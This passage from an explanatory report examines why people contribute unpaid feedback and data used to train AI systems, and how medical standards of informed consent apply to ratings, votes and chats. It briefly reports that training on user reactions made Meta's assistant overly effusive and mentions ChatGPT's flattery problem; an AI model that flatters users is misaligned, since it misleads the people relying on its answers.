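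This makes consent harder, since a person can know that a company trains on ratings without knowing what a particular rating will teach the model. Users can also contribute training data without reacting. Under Han and colleagues' method, an answer without a heart can become a negative example, so someone who avoids the button on purpose may still supply a label, which may be wrong.

Researchers are already testing feedback signals that don't require users to click a button. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used their webcams to estimate where they looked while reading chatbots' answers. This data raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%. Users can prevent eye tracking by refusing access to their camera, but a website can record mouse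 movements during ordinary use, and people can hardly read a long answer without scrolling or moving the mouse.

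## Why people contribute without pay

Tapping a heart in a chatbot takes a second, but Wikipedia editors, OpenAssistant volunteers and people who answer questions on Stack Overflow may give hundreds of hours. Researchers were studying their reasons long before AI companies trained on their work. Those reasons matter for consent because people usually give their time for a particular purpose. Someone who corrects an encyclopaedia so that readers can trust it hasn't necessarily agreed to help a company that sells a chatbot.

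### What contributors say about their motives

Most studies find that people contribute without pay because they enjoy the activity, learn from it, gain a reputation, feel they belong to a group, believe in the result as a public good, or want to use the result themselves. Amit and Feitelson (2024), in *A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development*, examined how such motives combine among programmers, many of whom work on open-source software that anyone can use and change. 521 people completed their survey, which asked about 11 influences on motivation, including pay and hostility from colleagues. Enjoyment, recognition, a sense of community and the other positive influences each made high motivation more likely, but none was necessary or sufficient by itself.

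More than a year later, 124 of the programmers answered again. Those who had come to enjoy the work more, or to feel more a part of the community, had often become more motivated overall. A stronger belief in the ideals of open source didn't predict a rise in motivation, so belief in a cause may bring people to a project without doing much to keep them motivated.

These programmers weren't all volunteers. Of those who answered the question about pay, 41% said they were paid. Their answers also need some caution, because Amit and Feitelson compared them with the programmers' public GitHub records and found that people had overestimated the quality of their code, how well they documented it and how productive they were. People may flatter themselves about their motives too, and there is no public record to check those against.

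Wikipedia's administrators, volunteers who can delete pages and block disruptive users, are a good test of unpaid motivation because much of their work is unpleasant. In *Fueling Volunteer Growth*, Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues (2026) surveyed administrators of six language editions in late 2024, and 805 of the 1,285 they contacted replied. Of these, 81% were proud of their work. Respondents cared most about helping others, fighting misinformation and keeping the site reliable, and less about recognition or friendship. Although 95.8% had experienced conflict in the role and 68.7% reported abuse or harassment, 86.9% rarely or never thought about quitting.

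A survey of current administrators reaches only the people who stayed. The researchers, who work for the Wikimedia Foundation, also interviewed seven former administrators, but they didn't contact any who had left on bad terms. One former administrator on French Wikipedia had given up the role after months of feeling guilty about not doing enough, which suggests that a sense of responsibility can lead volunteers to quit as well as to stay.

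Asikin-Garmager and colleagues also heard from 2,244 editors who were eligible to become administrators but hadn't applied. Among those with little interest in the role, 66.2% wanted to concentrate on editing and 54.7% thought administration would take too much time. These people already edited Wikipedia without pay, but they were unwilling to do administrative work. Since 2018, the number of active administrators has fallen in 14 of the 21 editions with the most administrators, mainly because too few new ones come forward.

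### How OpenAssistant's volunteers felt afterwards

Köpf and colleagues asked 270 OpenAssistant volunteers how much they agreed with several statements. The volunteers knew they were producing training data for AI, so their answers are more directly relevant to human feedback.

| Statement | Agreed | Neither | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, I'm glad I contributed | 95.6% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
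| It was clear how to contribute | 80.7% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| The tasks were enjoyable and engaging | 62.2% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| The tasks were repetitive | 41.5% | 37.0% | 21.5% |

At least a third of these volunteers (95.6% − 62.2% = 33.4%) were glad to have contributed but did not agree that the tasks were enjoyable. For them, the project's purpose or the company of other volunteers probably mattered more than fun. Writing the assistant's replies was the most demanding task, and many volunteers told the team that they enjoyed it most because it took them through so many topics.

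Recruiting through Discord probably made these results look better, because people who tried the website, found it dull and never joined the Discord had almost no chance of seeing the survey.

Even a perfect sample could show only whether volunteers were satisfied, not whether they had given informed consent beforehand. The satisfaction questions covered how to contribute but not whether volunteers knew that companies could use the data commercially, which was the point on which OpenAssistant's publicity and its terms differed. A volunteer could be glad to have helped build a free chatbot and still be surprised to find the same messages used in a commercial product.

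### Whether rewards weaken people's own motives

Psychologists have found that paying willing volunteers can backfire, because a reward sometimes weakens the motive they already had. This is called crowding out.

The classic demonstration is a 1973 experiment by Lepper and colleagues, which Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*. Lepper's team divided preschool children who already liked drawing into three groups. They promised one group a reward for drawing and then gave it, surprised another with a reward afterwards, and gave the third nothing. Later, with no reward on offer, the children who had been promised one spent significantly less of their free time drawing than the others. Judges also rated their drawings slightly lower.

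One common explanation is that people partly work out their own motives by watching what they do, so a child who drew for a prize may conclude that the prize was the reason. Another is that people like to feel they are acting freely, and a promised reward can make a choice feel like an obligation. A surprise reward has neither effect because it arrives after the child has finished drawing.

A large enough reward can increase effort despite crowding out. Suppose a volunteer labels 10 messages a week for pleasure. A small payment leads the volunteer to label 2 extra messages but reduces the number labeled for pleasure to 6, so the total falls to 8. A larger payment that leads to 10 extra messages, with the same reduction, raises the total to 16. If either payment stops, the volunteer labels only 6.

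Findings on the effects of pay seem to conflict. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, cites work showing that small payments to volunteers are often worse than no payment, while Santy and colleagues cite several studies in which higher pay brought more effort and better work.

Psychologists have long disagreed about how general the effect is. In 1994 Cameron and Pierce combined 96 experiments and found that rewards did no harm overall, apart from a small loss of interest when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task. In 1999 Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 experiments and found that expected tangible rewards did reduce the time people later chose to spend on an activity, though less for college students than for children. Both reviews found that praise increased interest. The drawing experiment is therefore a better guide to the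 effect of promised prizes than of thanks, and the risk may be smaller for adults.

### An award for new Wikipedia editors

Gallus tested a reward close to praise on German-language Wikipedia between September 2012 and July 2013. Each month, a program and then a manual check removed vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts from the list of new editors. This left about 370 people who had contributed at least twice, and Gallus chose 150 of them at random. They received a digital badge called "Edelweiss with Star" on their discussion pages, and their usernames appeared on an official list of winners.

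In the month after the award, 42% of the 1,617 recipients made at least one edit, compared with 35% of the 2,390 similar newcomers who hadn't received it. The badge that produced this difference cost almost nothing. The effect was smaller for edits to articles alone (36% against 32%), but recipients remained more active overall in each of the next four quarters. They were also more willing to do tedious work behind the scenes, which Gallus takes as a sign that they had begun to see themselves as members of the community.

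Most Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, so the badge was very unlikely to have helped anyone's career. The badge was also unexpected, like the reward that did no harm in the drawing experiment. But an award can't replace the interest that brings someone to the site, and more than half of the recipients still made no edits the following month.

The newcomers didn't know they were in an experiment. The award page described the badge as an honour for new editors' valuable contributions and didn't mention that chance had decided who got it. Telling them would have changed the behaviour Gallus wanted to measure. Still, the badge may have appealed to recipients partly because they thought an experienced editor had picked out their work, so volunteers' motivation can depend on not knowing how they were chosen.

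### Points, levels and leaderboards

Points and leaderboards differ from a surprise award because people know about them while they work. In 2012, IBM researchers built an internal website that asked employees to match Twitter accounts with the colleagues who owned them. Nobody was paid for this. In *Experiments on Motivational Feedback for Crowdsourced Workers*, Lee, Dugan and colleagues (2013) randomly gave each new user one of seven versions of the site. Over six months, 437 people completed at least one task.

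| What the site showed | Tasks per contributor | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 6.0 | 75% |
| The user's own total | 4.5 | 64% |
| Everyone's combined total | 2.4 | 32% |
| Both totals | 4.7 | 59% |
| Own total, with levels to reach | 11.6 | 89% |
| Combined total, with a leaderboard | 20.7 | 86% |
| Both totals, with levels and a leaderboard | 14.5 | 60% |

The three versions with game features accounted for 73.7% of all tasks. Levels produced the most work on the first day, while the leaderboard was better at bringing people back over the following months. Lee and colleagues had expected game features to encourage cheating, but contributors who saw only levels or only a leaderboard were more accurate than those who saw no feedback.

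Accuracy fell to 60% when the site combined the two, and some of the busiest contributors were careless. The researchers suspect that these people were playing for the rewards and had stopped concentrating on the task, and one person who had cheated said the same. The averages are also sensitive to a few enthusiasts, whom the leaderboard motivated to do an enormous amount while most people did very little.

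Lee and colleagues also argue that weak feedback is worse than none, because plain totals seemed to put people off. Their test doesn't support this for the amount of work people did, since the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

OpenAssistant used both levels and leaderboards, the combination that went wrong at IBM. IBM's site counted every answer, right or wrong, but many of OpenAssistant's points depended on other volunteers' rankings, which gave people a reason to be careful. Neither project tested what happens when points are removed, which is when crowding out should be easiest to see.

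### Whether paying for data makes it worse

Santy and colleagues apply the idea of crowding out to all data collection for AI. They argue that platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pay people small fees for tiny tasks, gradually destroy any interest workers had in the tasks. Workers then look for the fastest way to finish, and increasingly they have an AI model do the job. The platforms respond with more incentives and tighter control, which makes the work feel even less like a choice. Wikipedia and Reddit, by contrast, get some of the best human writing on the internet without paying for it.

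The argument is plausible, but *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* is a position paper and contains no new experiment. Its comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of payment, because Mechanical Turk pays little, splits the work into fragments and gives workers no say in what they do. Santy and colleagues observe that freelance sites, which offer larger projects and higher pay, often get better work than Mechanical Turk. This suggests that low pay and dull tasks may harm the quality of work more than payment itself does.

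Crowding out also requires that people were interested in the task before they were paid. Lepper and colleagues deliberately chose children who liked drawing, but few people would sort toxic messages for fun. Paying less therefore can't restore interest among workers who came only for the money.

Working for free doesn't guarantee honest effort either. Some of OpenAssistant's unpaid volunteers pasted in text from ChatGPT, the same shortcut that Santy and colleagues attribute to paid workers, although the points system may have tempted them. Volunteers also choose what to work on, so a project may get very little in some languages, as OpenAssistant did in Hindi. A developer who needs contributions in a particular language, or needs someone to do dull safety testing, will usually have to pay for them.

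A more cynical objection is that praising people's love of the work is convenient for anyone who would rather not pay them. A company can claim that payment makes the data worse, keep the money, and call this respect for its contributors. Even if the claim were correct, it would only show how to get good data, and volunteers who work better unpaid may still deserve a share of the profits.

Santy and colleagues still say that developers should recognise contributors and compensate them fairly, perhaps by giving them a stake in the value their data creates. To protect people's own motives, they suggest rewarding contributors afterwards instead of promising payment in advance. This fits the drawing experiment, but contributors can't bargain over a reward they don't expect or rely on it to pay the rent. It would also be hard to repeat, because people would start to expect surprise payments once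 a company was known for them.

They find collecting data through games the most promising alternative. In the ESP Game, which appeared in 2004, players scored points with a partner by describing images, and the millions of labels they produced helped Google improve its image search. The exchange looks fair because players had fun, but the more absorbing a game is, the less likely they are to think of it as work for someone else. A design that protects people's enjoyment can make it harder for them to notice what they are contributing to.

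### When contributors learn that AI companies use their work

If people contribute for a particular purpose, some will probably stop when they learn their work is being used for another. The best evidence comes from photographers on Unsplash, a website where people share photographs for anyone to use free of charge. In 2020 Unsplash released 25,000 of these photographs for training commercial AI systems. The set included only some photographers' work, and before the release those photographers had behaved much like the rest.

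Staub, Peukert and colleagues found that photographers with pictures in the dataset uploaded about 40% fewer new images than comparable photographers without any, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, an article from Esade, the Spanish business school where Staub works. The photographers with pictures in the dataset were also more likely to leave the site. The gap widened after August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion became widely available and many more people learned what such a dataset could be used for.

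Professionals and people with many pictures in the set reacted most strongly. Affected photographers were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that bars the use of its images for AI training. Unsplash+ offered both money and the ban, so it isn't clear which attracted them. The researchers found no significant change in Instagram activity, so the photographers hadn't simply lost interest in sharing pictures or moved their work there.

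Nobody asked the photographers why they uploaded less, so the researchers infer the reason from the pattern. Still, the comparison makes it less likely that competition from AI-generated pictures alone was the reason, because that competition should have affected every photographer on the site, including both groups. It may not explain the whole gap after 2022, because people in the dataset could have had more reason to fear that a generator would copy their style.

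Staub and colleagues also estimate that over three years the release reduced the variety of new images on Unsplash by around 4% and increased repetition by 2.5%. If the most committed contributors leave first, the harm to a site can be greater than the drop in uploads.

People who vote on answers or undo vandalism might react less strongly than photographers, whose pictures show their personal style and may earn them a living. They are also less likely to find out that their contributions were used, because few could check whether a training set included their votes.

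### When AI replaces the site

People can also stop contributing without objecting to anything. A programmer who gets a good answer from ChatGPT has no reason to post the question on Stack Overflow. The people who answered such questions for pleasure or reputation then have fewer to answer.

In 2024, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated the size of this effect in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, whose questions ChatGPT then handled badly. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. The researchers regard this as a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too. Experienced and inexperienced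 users cut back by similar amounts, and the ratings of the remaining posts didn't change significantly, so the site wasn't just losing its easiest questions. ChatGPT has improved a lot since then, so the mathematics forums would no longer be a safe comparison.

Santy and colleagues attribute a decline at Stack Overflow to anger. They say users changed or deleted their own answers to keep AI companies from profiting from them, and that the resulting bans and boycott lowered engagement. But the reports they cite date from 2024, and the 25% fall had happened by mid-2023, so the protests can't have caused it, though they may have made a later decline worse.

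Illustrators have experienced similar replacement. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* examined Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, after the launch of a major image generator. ("Crowd out" here refers to competition from AI, not the effect of rewards on motives.) Illustrators who didn't adopt AI as their main tool uploaded significantly less, partly because viewers bookmarked their work less. Comic artists, whose pictures must match from one panel to the next, cut back less. If anger about AI training had been the main cause, comic artists would presumably have had as much reason to cut back.

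Asking permission, or letting people withhold their work from AI training, might have kept some of Unsplash's photographers, but it wouldn't bring back a programmer who now finds it quicker to ask a chatbot. That programmer may still be giving feedback, by accepting code or tapping a thumbs-down. However, that feedback goes privately to the chatbot's owner, whereas a vote on Stack Overflow helped the next person with the same question.

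## What meaningful consent requires

Unsplash's photographers had agreed to let anyone use their pictures, yet many uploaded less after the pictures went into an AI dataset. Permission for one use may not cover another, even when a licence seems to allow both. Medicine has the most developed account of what makes consent genuine, largely because researchers have abused people who never gave it. Under the Nuremberg Code, written after the Nazi experiments, voluntary consent is "absolutely essential" in medical research. People disagree about how much of the medical standard should apply to voting on a chatbot's answer, because voting is far less dangerous than taking an experimental drug.

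### The standard account from medicine

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the philosopher Nir Eyal explains that people consent to an action "under a certain description", so a patient who agrees to a blood test hasn't agreed to other procedures that use a needle. The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp helped make autonomy, a person's control over their own choices, the main justification for requiring consent. They define consent as an autonomous authorisation, which requires disclosure, understanding, a voluntary choice and an act that gives permission. Ethicists also require that the person be capable of deciding, which matters for children who use chatbots.

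Doctors have often accepted less than meaningful consent. A separate reference article, also titled *Informed Consent*, cites polls in which most American physicians took "informed consent" to mean a signed form or a disclosure.

Courts have used three standards for how much a doctor must disclose to a patient: what doctors normally mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would find relevant. Suppose someone is about to tap a heart in Meta AI. If Meta followed the custom among AI companies, it might say very little. A reasonable user would probably want to know that the heart may train a commercial product, but not how much weight it carries in training. An illustrator who objects to generative AI might want to know which products the training will improve. The reasonable-person standard best suits a service with millions of users, because the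 company can't write a separate notice for each one. A vague promise to "improve our services" would not meet that standard.

People who hire workers for AI projects lack a common standard for when to warn them about distressing material. For *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 designers of paid online tasks that can involve such material, including messages about suicide. The designers relied on their own judgement, and many saw a conflict between warning workers and getting good data.

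**Understanding.** Patients in clinical trials often think the trial is meant to treat them, when its purpose is to gain knowledge. A chatbot user makes a similar mistake if they tap thumbs-down to get a better answer in the same chat when the rating only helps to train a later model. Faden and Beauchamp hold that a serious misunderstanding can mean the person never authorised what happened. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can still be valid even if the person hasn't understood everything that ought to be disclosed. Some philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough.

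That view partly defends a company whose users skip a clear notice. But a doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a major risk should try to explain it again. A company that learns most users misunderstand its notice should do the same, rather than just pointing out that the notice was on the screen.

**Voluntariness.** A programmer whose employer requires a particular coding assistant may have no practical way to avoid its terms. Medical ethics suggests that a lack of good alternatives doesn't always invalidate consent. Doctors may give a drug with awful side effects to a rich patient who agrees to it because the only alternative is death. The case is more troubling when a poor patient can get the drug only by joining a risky trial. The choice to join becomes more voluntary if the researchers offer the drug either way. A chatbot company can do the same by giving equal service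 to people who refuse to let it train on their data.

**Authorisation.** A patient who holds out an arm for a needle gives permission without speaking, because everyone understands the gesture. A Wikipedia editor who undoes vandalism also acts deliberately, but to repair the page, and the edit isn't generally understood as permission to train a chatbot. Someone who reads an answer in Meta AI and doesn't tap a heart has made no gesture at all, yet Han and colleagues used the absence of a heart as a training label.

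Defenders of opt-out systems sometimes appeal to presumed consent, as in countries where doctors may take organs from dead people who never objected. Presumed consent can mean that people silently agreed, which is often untrue, or that they would have agreed if asked, which is a guess. The great benefit to organ recipients may still justify the policy, but only as a reason to act without consent.

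### Why training data makes consent harder

A company often can't say what it will eventually do with the data it collects. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argued that proper advance notice is impossible because new products depend on uses that nobody has anticipated. They also described a "transparency paradox," in which a notice short enough to read leaves out important details, while a complete one confuses even experts. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) applies a similar argument to generative AI, which can produce countless outputs that a person couldn't have foreseen when agreeing to the use of their data.

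However, patients can consent to a trial of a drug with unknown side effects, as long as the researchers are honest about what they do know. Meta couldn't have warned users that training on their heart reactions would make the assistant say goodbye too often, because its researchers discovered this later, but it could have told them that it would use those reactions to train the assistant.

Medicine also allows broad consent. Since 2018, US rules have let people who give blood for one study authorise its use in future studies without a new request each time. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), a paper about AI models trained on brain data, recommends that broad consent forms name general-purpose AI training, reuse in other fields and possible commercial applications, rather than only "future research". A chatbot company could put the same three points in a short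 notice.

Better notices can't help with contributions people have already made. Many Stack Exchange members voted years before anyone used votes to train chatbots. For older brain data, the paper recommends checking what people originally agreed to and leaving out datasets where nobody had considered this kind of training, unless developers get further permission or have a strong justification. Under India's data law, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company whose customers' original consent didn't cover AI training must ask again, anonymise their personal data or do without it.

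A few people's choice to share information can also expose everyone who resembles them, which Barocas and Nissenbaum call the "tyranny of the minority". Their example is the American retailer Target, which studied the purchases of customers who had used its baby-shower registry to learn which purchases suggested pregnancy. It then looked for the same pattern among customers who had not told it they were pregnant.

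Reward models generalise in much the same way, as Ouyang and colleagues found when they tested theirs on contractors whose ratings it hadn't been trained on. Someone who refuses to rate answers will therefore still use a chatbot fitted to other people's tastes, and the company will hardly notice the missing ratings. Refusal does more to protect a private conversation, but it can still fail if a friend pastes your message into a chatbot to ask how to reply, because the friend's consent doesn't cover you.

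Finally, people in medical research can withdraw at any time. People who give feedback on AI models can stop voting, but there is no simple way to remove their past votes from a trained model. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, describes "reluctant data contributors" who would take their data out of AI training if they could. One had felt properly informed when she agreed, then found that in some contexts she had no way to change her mind. Before collecting feedback, a company should explain that removing it later may be impossible. A delay before use, such as ShareLM's 24 hours, probably gives people more control than a promise to handle removal requests later.

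### Whether a click is enough

The simplest defence of current practice is that contributors have already agreed to it. A Stack Exchange member who posts an answer under an open licence deliberately lets strangers reuse it for unspecified purposes. This is a strong argument for using the text of answers, but it does little to justify using votes, which the licence doesn't cover.

Clicking "I agree" is weak evidence of a choice. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that very few people pay close attention to consent notices, which are often long, legalistic and designed to steer them towards agreeing. Someone who ignores a short, clear notice may still have had a fair chance to understand it, but this is much harder to say of a term deep in a legal document. By using Arena, for example, people plausibly authorise the sharing with AI companies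 described in its FAQ, but not the permanent licence in its terms.

Another defence is that a single vote harms nobody. Medical ethics relaxes its consent requirements when little is at stake, and US rules let ethics boards waive consent for many studies that involve minimal risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for requiring consent is stronger when the risk is greater, when what is involved is more important, private or controversial, and when the person asking has a conflict of interest.

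A short, prominent notice seems sufficient for votes, which carry little risk and usually reveal little. Some notice still seems necessary because many people object to AI training, and the company that decides whether to ask permission also profits from the data. A conversation can reveal an illness or a failing marriage, so training on it should require a separate, explicit choice.

Critics reply that small contributions add up. One heart changes almost nothing, but about 100,000 of them helped make Meta's assistant noticeably more effusive. The small size of each contribution also weakens the case for ignoring refusals. If one person's votes barely matter, the company loses almost nothing by leaving them out. It would lose much only if people refused en masse, which would be good evidence that they object.

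Companies also can't replace consent by arguing that everyone benefits from better models. Governments change traffic rules to save lives without asking every driver, but they answer to voters, and chatbot users can't vote out a company's managers. People who refuse to contribute also benefit from better models, which may make refusing a little selfish, but they still haven't consented. Feedback also doesn't always improve a model, as ChatGPT's flattery problem showed.

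Asking for consent before every thumbs-up would be impractical. Constant requests would exhaust people, and Kyi and colleagues agree that frequent notices make users stop paying attention. A company can instead ask once for each purpose and remember the answer. To reduce fatigue without treating silence as agreement, it could also let people choose to skip the details and give standing permission, provided they can easily take it back.

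People lose more by leaving some services than others. An occasional chatbot user can switch to a rival, although this achieves little if the rival has the same terms. A Stack Overflow member who leaves gives up a reputation that may have taken years to earn. A company that makes training a condition of using its service causes part of this loss, and it could prevent that part by letting people refuse training and stay.

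### Whether a use fits its setting

In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Helen Nissenbaum argues that better notices can't solve the basic problem, which is that people can't understand everything relevant when they agree. She says the norms of each setting should limit what a website may collect and share. For instance, patients expect a doctor to discuss their symptoms with a specialist, but not with their employer.

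Her theory, contextual integrity, describes any movement of information by five features, which Diamantis summarises in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*. They can be applied to a vote on Stack Exchange as follows.

| Feature | When a member votes | When a developer trains on the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The member | The site, through its public archive |
| Recipient | The site and its readers | An AI developer |
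| Person the information is about | The voter, and the writer of the answer | The same people |
| Type of information | An opinion about an answer | The same opinion |
| Rule for passing it on | The site shows a total to help readers | The developer downloads totals to train a model |

The first step in Nissenbaum's test is to compare the new use with the established norms of the setting, or of a similar one if the setting is new. If the use departs from those norms, the second step is to judge whether it still serves the setting's purposes or broader moral values. Training on Stack Exchange votes changes who receives them and under what rule, so it needs justification. A developer could say that a chatbot spreads programming knowledge, which is the site's purpose. A critic could answer that ChatGPT drew people away from the site and left less knowledge available to the public.

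The test also explains why using Wikipedia's reverts to improve the site's own vandalism detector seems more acceptable than using them to train a commercial chatbot. Both uses may go ahead without individual permission, but the detector serves the purpose editors had when they made the reverts.

Diamantis objects that contextual integrity is too uncertain to use as a legal standard. Judges would have to choose what to compare and how to weigh the values, and companies with more money and court experience would gradually win more of these arguments. The Stack Exchange example supports this worry, since both sides can appeal to the site's purpose. The theory is still useful for identifying what has changed when someone repurposes a contribution, but it doesn't settle who should decide whether the change is acceptable.

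### Letting communities decide

Kyi and colleagues propose giving that decision to a "consent assembly", modelled on the citizens' assemblies that some governments use for difficult political questions. A regulator or company would submit a written request to use data for a particular purpose. Organisers would then choose members by lottery so that the group resembled the affected population. Citizens' assemblies typically send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations and select 30 to 200 people.

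The assembly's members would hear from the company, regulators and privacy groups, then discuss the request. They could agree, refuse or set conditions. One of the researchers' two scenarios is the reuse of existing data to train generative AI, where asking everyone individually may be impossible. Each assembly would consider a purpose instead of a single company, so that fewer assemblies are needed, and could then make finer distinctions between types of organisation or data.

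This would give at least some people enough time to understand the request and consider its effects on others. A collective refusal could also change a company's behaviour, which one user's refusal rarely does. Ordinary citizens seem able to agree on complex subjects. In one study that Kyi and colleagues cite, three-quarters of the policies proposed in citizens' assemblies had more than 90% support.

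But an assembly can't give consent in the medical sense for someone who disagrees with it. An outvoted Wikipedia editor, for example, hasn't authorised anything. Kyi and colleagues recognise that a majority could neglect groups with particular reasons for caution, and suggest that those groups might decide for themselves. Their proposal is also a design exercise that they haven't tested with a real company. An assembly would be easier to defend if it set limits on what companies may ask for and left individuals free to refuse any request within those limits.

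Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that in medical research, an ethics board examines a study before anyone sees the consent form, so a patient's signature isn't the only safeguard. Whether people who supply AI feedback get the protection of an ethics review depends partly on whether they count as research subjects.

### Whether contributors are research subjects

The main US rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, apply to institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow them. Under these rules, a living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them through interaction or intervention and then uses, studies or analyses it, or if the researcher uses or generates identifiable private information about them.

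Whether crowdworkers are research subjects is disputed, and the answer depends on whether a study collects information about them. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) distinguishes information about workers from information that merely comes from them. When workers label the nouns and verbs in a text, the researchers learn about the text. Workers in another study were research subjects because each wrote seven truths and seven lies, and the researchers analysed how deception varied with age and gender.

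Kaushik and colleagues argue that workers who label text are more like extra members of the research team than research subjects. Researchers often do the same labelling, and nobody considers them subjects of their own experiments. If supplying information for a study were enough to make someone a subject, every laboratory assistant would be a subject too.

Others read the rule more broadly. According to Kaushik and colleagues, Shmueli and colleagues suggest that all such crowdwork is research on human subjects. University ethics boards also differ from one another. Loyola University's guidance covers published research that involves interaction with people, while under Whittier College's, questions about things, products or policies may not count as human subjects research.

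Preference data can fall on either side of Kaushik and colleagues' distinction. When contributors vote on which of two sums is correct, researchers learn about the sums, but a vote on which answer about abortion is better also reveals something about the voter. If researchers compare such votes by religion or nationality, the voters become research subjects.

Researchers can also avoid review by dividing the work. One team collects labels and publishes them with an anonymous code for each worker, and another uses the codes to study the workers. In one case, the second team trained models to predict which worker had written a text. Review may not be required for either study, though it would be for a single study that did both. Kaushik and colleagues propose closing this loophole by adding "releases" to the list of activities in the definition, so that a team planning to publish such data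 would need approval before collecting it. They also want boards to consider related studies together.

Kaushik and colleagues recommend using employment and labour rules to protect workers who aren't research subjects. This is reasonable for paid annotators, but unpaid contributors, such as OpenAssistant volunteers who ranked replies or Arena voters, may be neither research subjects nor employees. Classifying them all as research subjects wouldn't fully protect them, because many AI companies may not be bound by the Common Rule.

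### How often AI papers mention consent

In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) checked what researchers reported when they collected new data from crowdworkers. They examined papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and from the publisher Springer's AI journals. For comparison, they included Springer's psychology papers and papers from CHI, a conference on how people interact with computers.

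| Where the papers appeared | Papers | Mentioned ethics review | Mentioned payment | Mentioned consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–2022 | 128 | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| NeurIPS, 2018–2021 | 143 | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| Springer AI journals, 2018–2021 | 275 | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 42% | 74% | 41% |
| Springer psychology, 2021 | 268 | 72% | 65% | 72% |

The comparison is partly unfair, because 95% of the psychology papers studied people's behaviour, while most of the conference papers asked people to judge a model's output. Among papers that studied behaviour, 45% at NeurIPS mentioned consent, compared with 74% in psychology. The NeurIPS figure is based on only 22 papers, but it suggests that the type of task explains much of the gap, though not all of it. Researchers may also have obtained consent without mentioning it.

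Reporting improved after the NeurIPS conference introduced a checklist in 2021 that included a question about wages. The share of papers mentioning payment rose from 12% to 54% in a year. The checklist also included a question about ethics review but none directly about consent, and the share of papers mentioning consent rose from 9% to 17%.

### PRISM: asking 1,500 people properly

PRISM, a dataset of human feedback from late 2023, shows that researchers can collect feedback under the kind of procedure psychologists use. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used the research platform Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They completed a survey, talked to 21 language models about subjects such as religion and abortion, and rated the answers. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

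An ethics committee at the University of Oxford approved the study. Before starting, participants read a consent form that described both stages in plain language and warned that the models might produce harmful or inaccurate text. The form explained that the researchers would publish the data with number codes instead of names, and that some demographic details could identify a person. It also gave contact details for questions and complaints. Participants ticked a box to confirm that they were over 18 and agreed to take part.

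Participants could stop at any time, although they would lose payment for an unfinished stage. They could also withdraw their data within 14 days. Kirk and colleagues accept later requests to remove data from the published dataset and promise to act within 30 days of confirming the person's identity, but they cannot remove it from copies that others have already downloaded.

Even this careful form did not tell participants that a company might train a product on the conversations. It said the data would serve "research purposes" and future studies, but the dataset's terms also allow people to use it to develop AI systems, and the licence for participants' own writing permits commercial use. Adding one sentence about these uses would have fixed the omission.

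Kirk and colleagues acknowledge another limit, calling the participation "thin" because they can't give participants the power to change how companies' models behave. Good consent let participants decide whether to contribute, but gave them no say over what happened next.

### How the conditions apply to each group

The table rates how well the use of contributions for AI training typically meets the four conditions. Individual projects may do better or worse.

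| Contributor | Disclosure | Understanding | Voluntariness | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM participants | Met for research; unmet for commercial use | Probably met for research | Met | Met for research; disputed for commercial use |
| Other paid annotators | Disputed: they know the task, but often not the client or purpose | Disputed, for the same reason | Disputed where they depend on the income | Met for the task they accepted |
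| OpenAssistant's volunteers | Met for open AI training; disputed for commercial use | Probably met for open AI training | Met | Met for open AI training; disputed for commercial use |
| Members of community sites | Unmet for older votes and edits | Unmet where they couldn't have known of the use | Met for taking part; disputed for the reuse | Disputed for openly licensed text; unmet for votes |
| Arena voters | Met for the basic purpose; disputed for the full licence | Disputed | Mostly met, since rival services exist | Disputed, because merely using the site counts as agreement |
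| Ordinary chatbot users | Disputed: it depends on the notice | Disputed | Disputed where refusing means losing the service | Disputed for deliberate ratings; unmet for silence, unless they had agreed beforehand |

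## What contributors are told, and what they can refuse or withdraw

Most chatbot companies now tell users, in their settings or help pages, that they may train models on conversations. How much a user can refuse depends on the company, the country and whether the user presses a feedback button. European law gives people more control than American law does. Under both, feedback is much harder to withdraw once a company has trained a model on it.

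### What the companies' settings do

The table compares the terms for personal accounts in the second half of 2026. Its sources are OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*; Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and *How long do you store my data?*; Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*; and a help page from Meta.

| Company and date of its pages | Do chats train models? | How to refuse | How long the company keeps chats | Giving feedback after refusing |
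|---|---|---|---|---|
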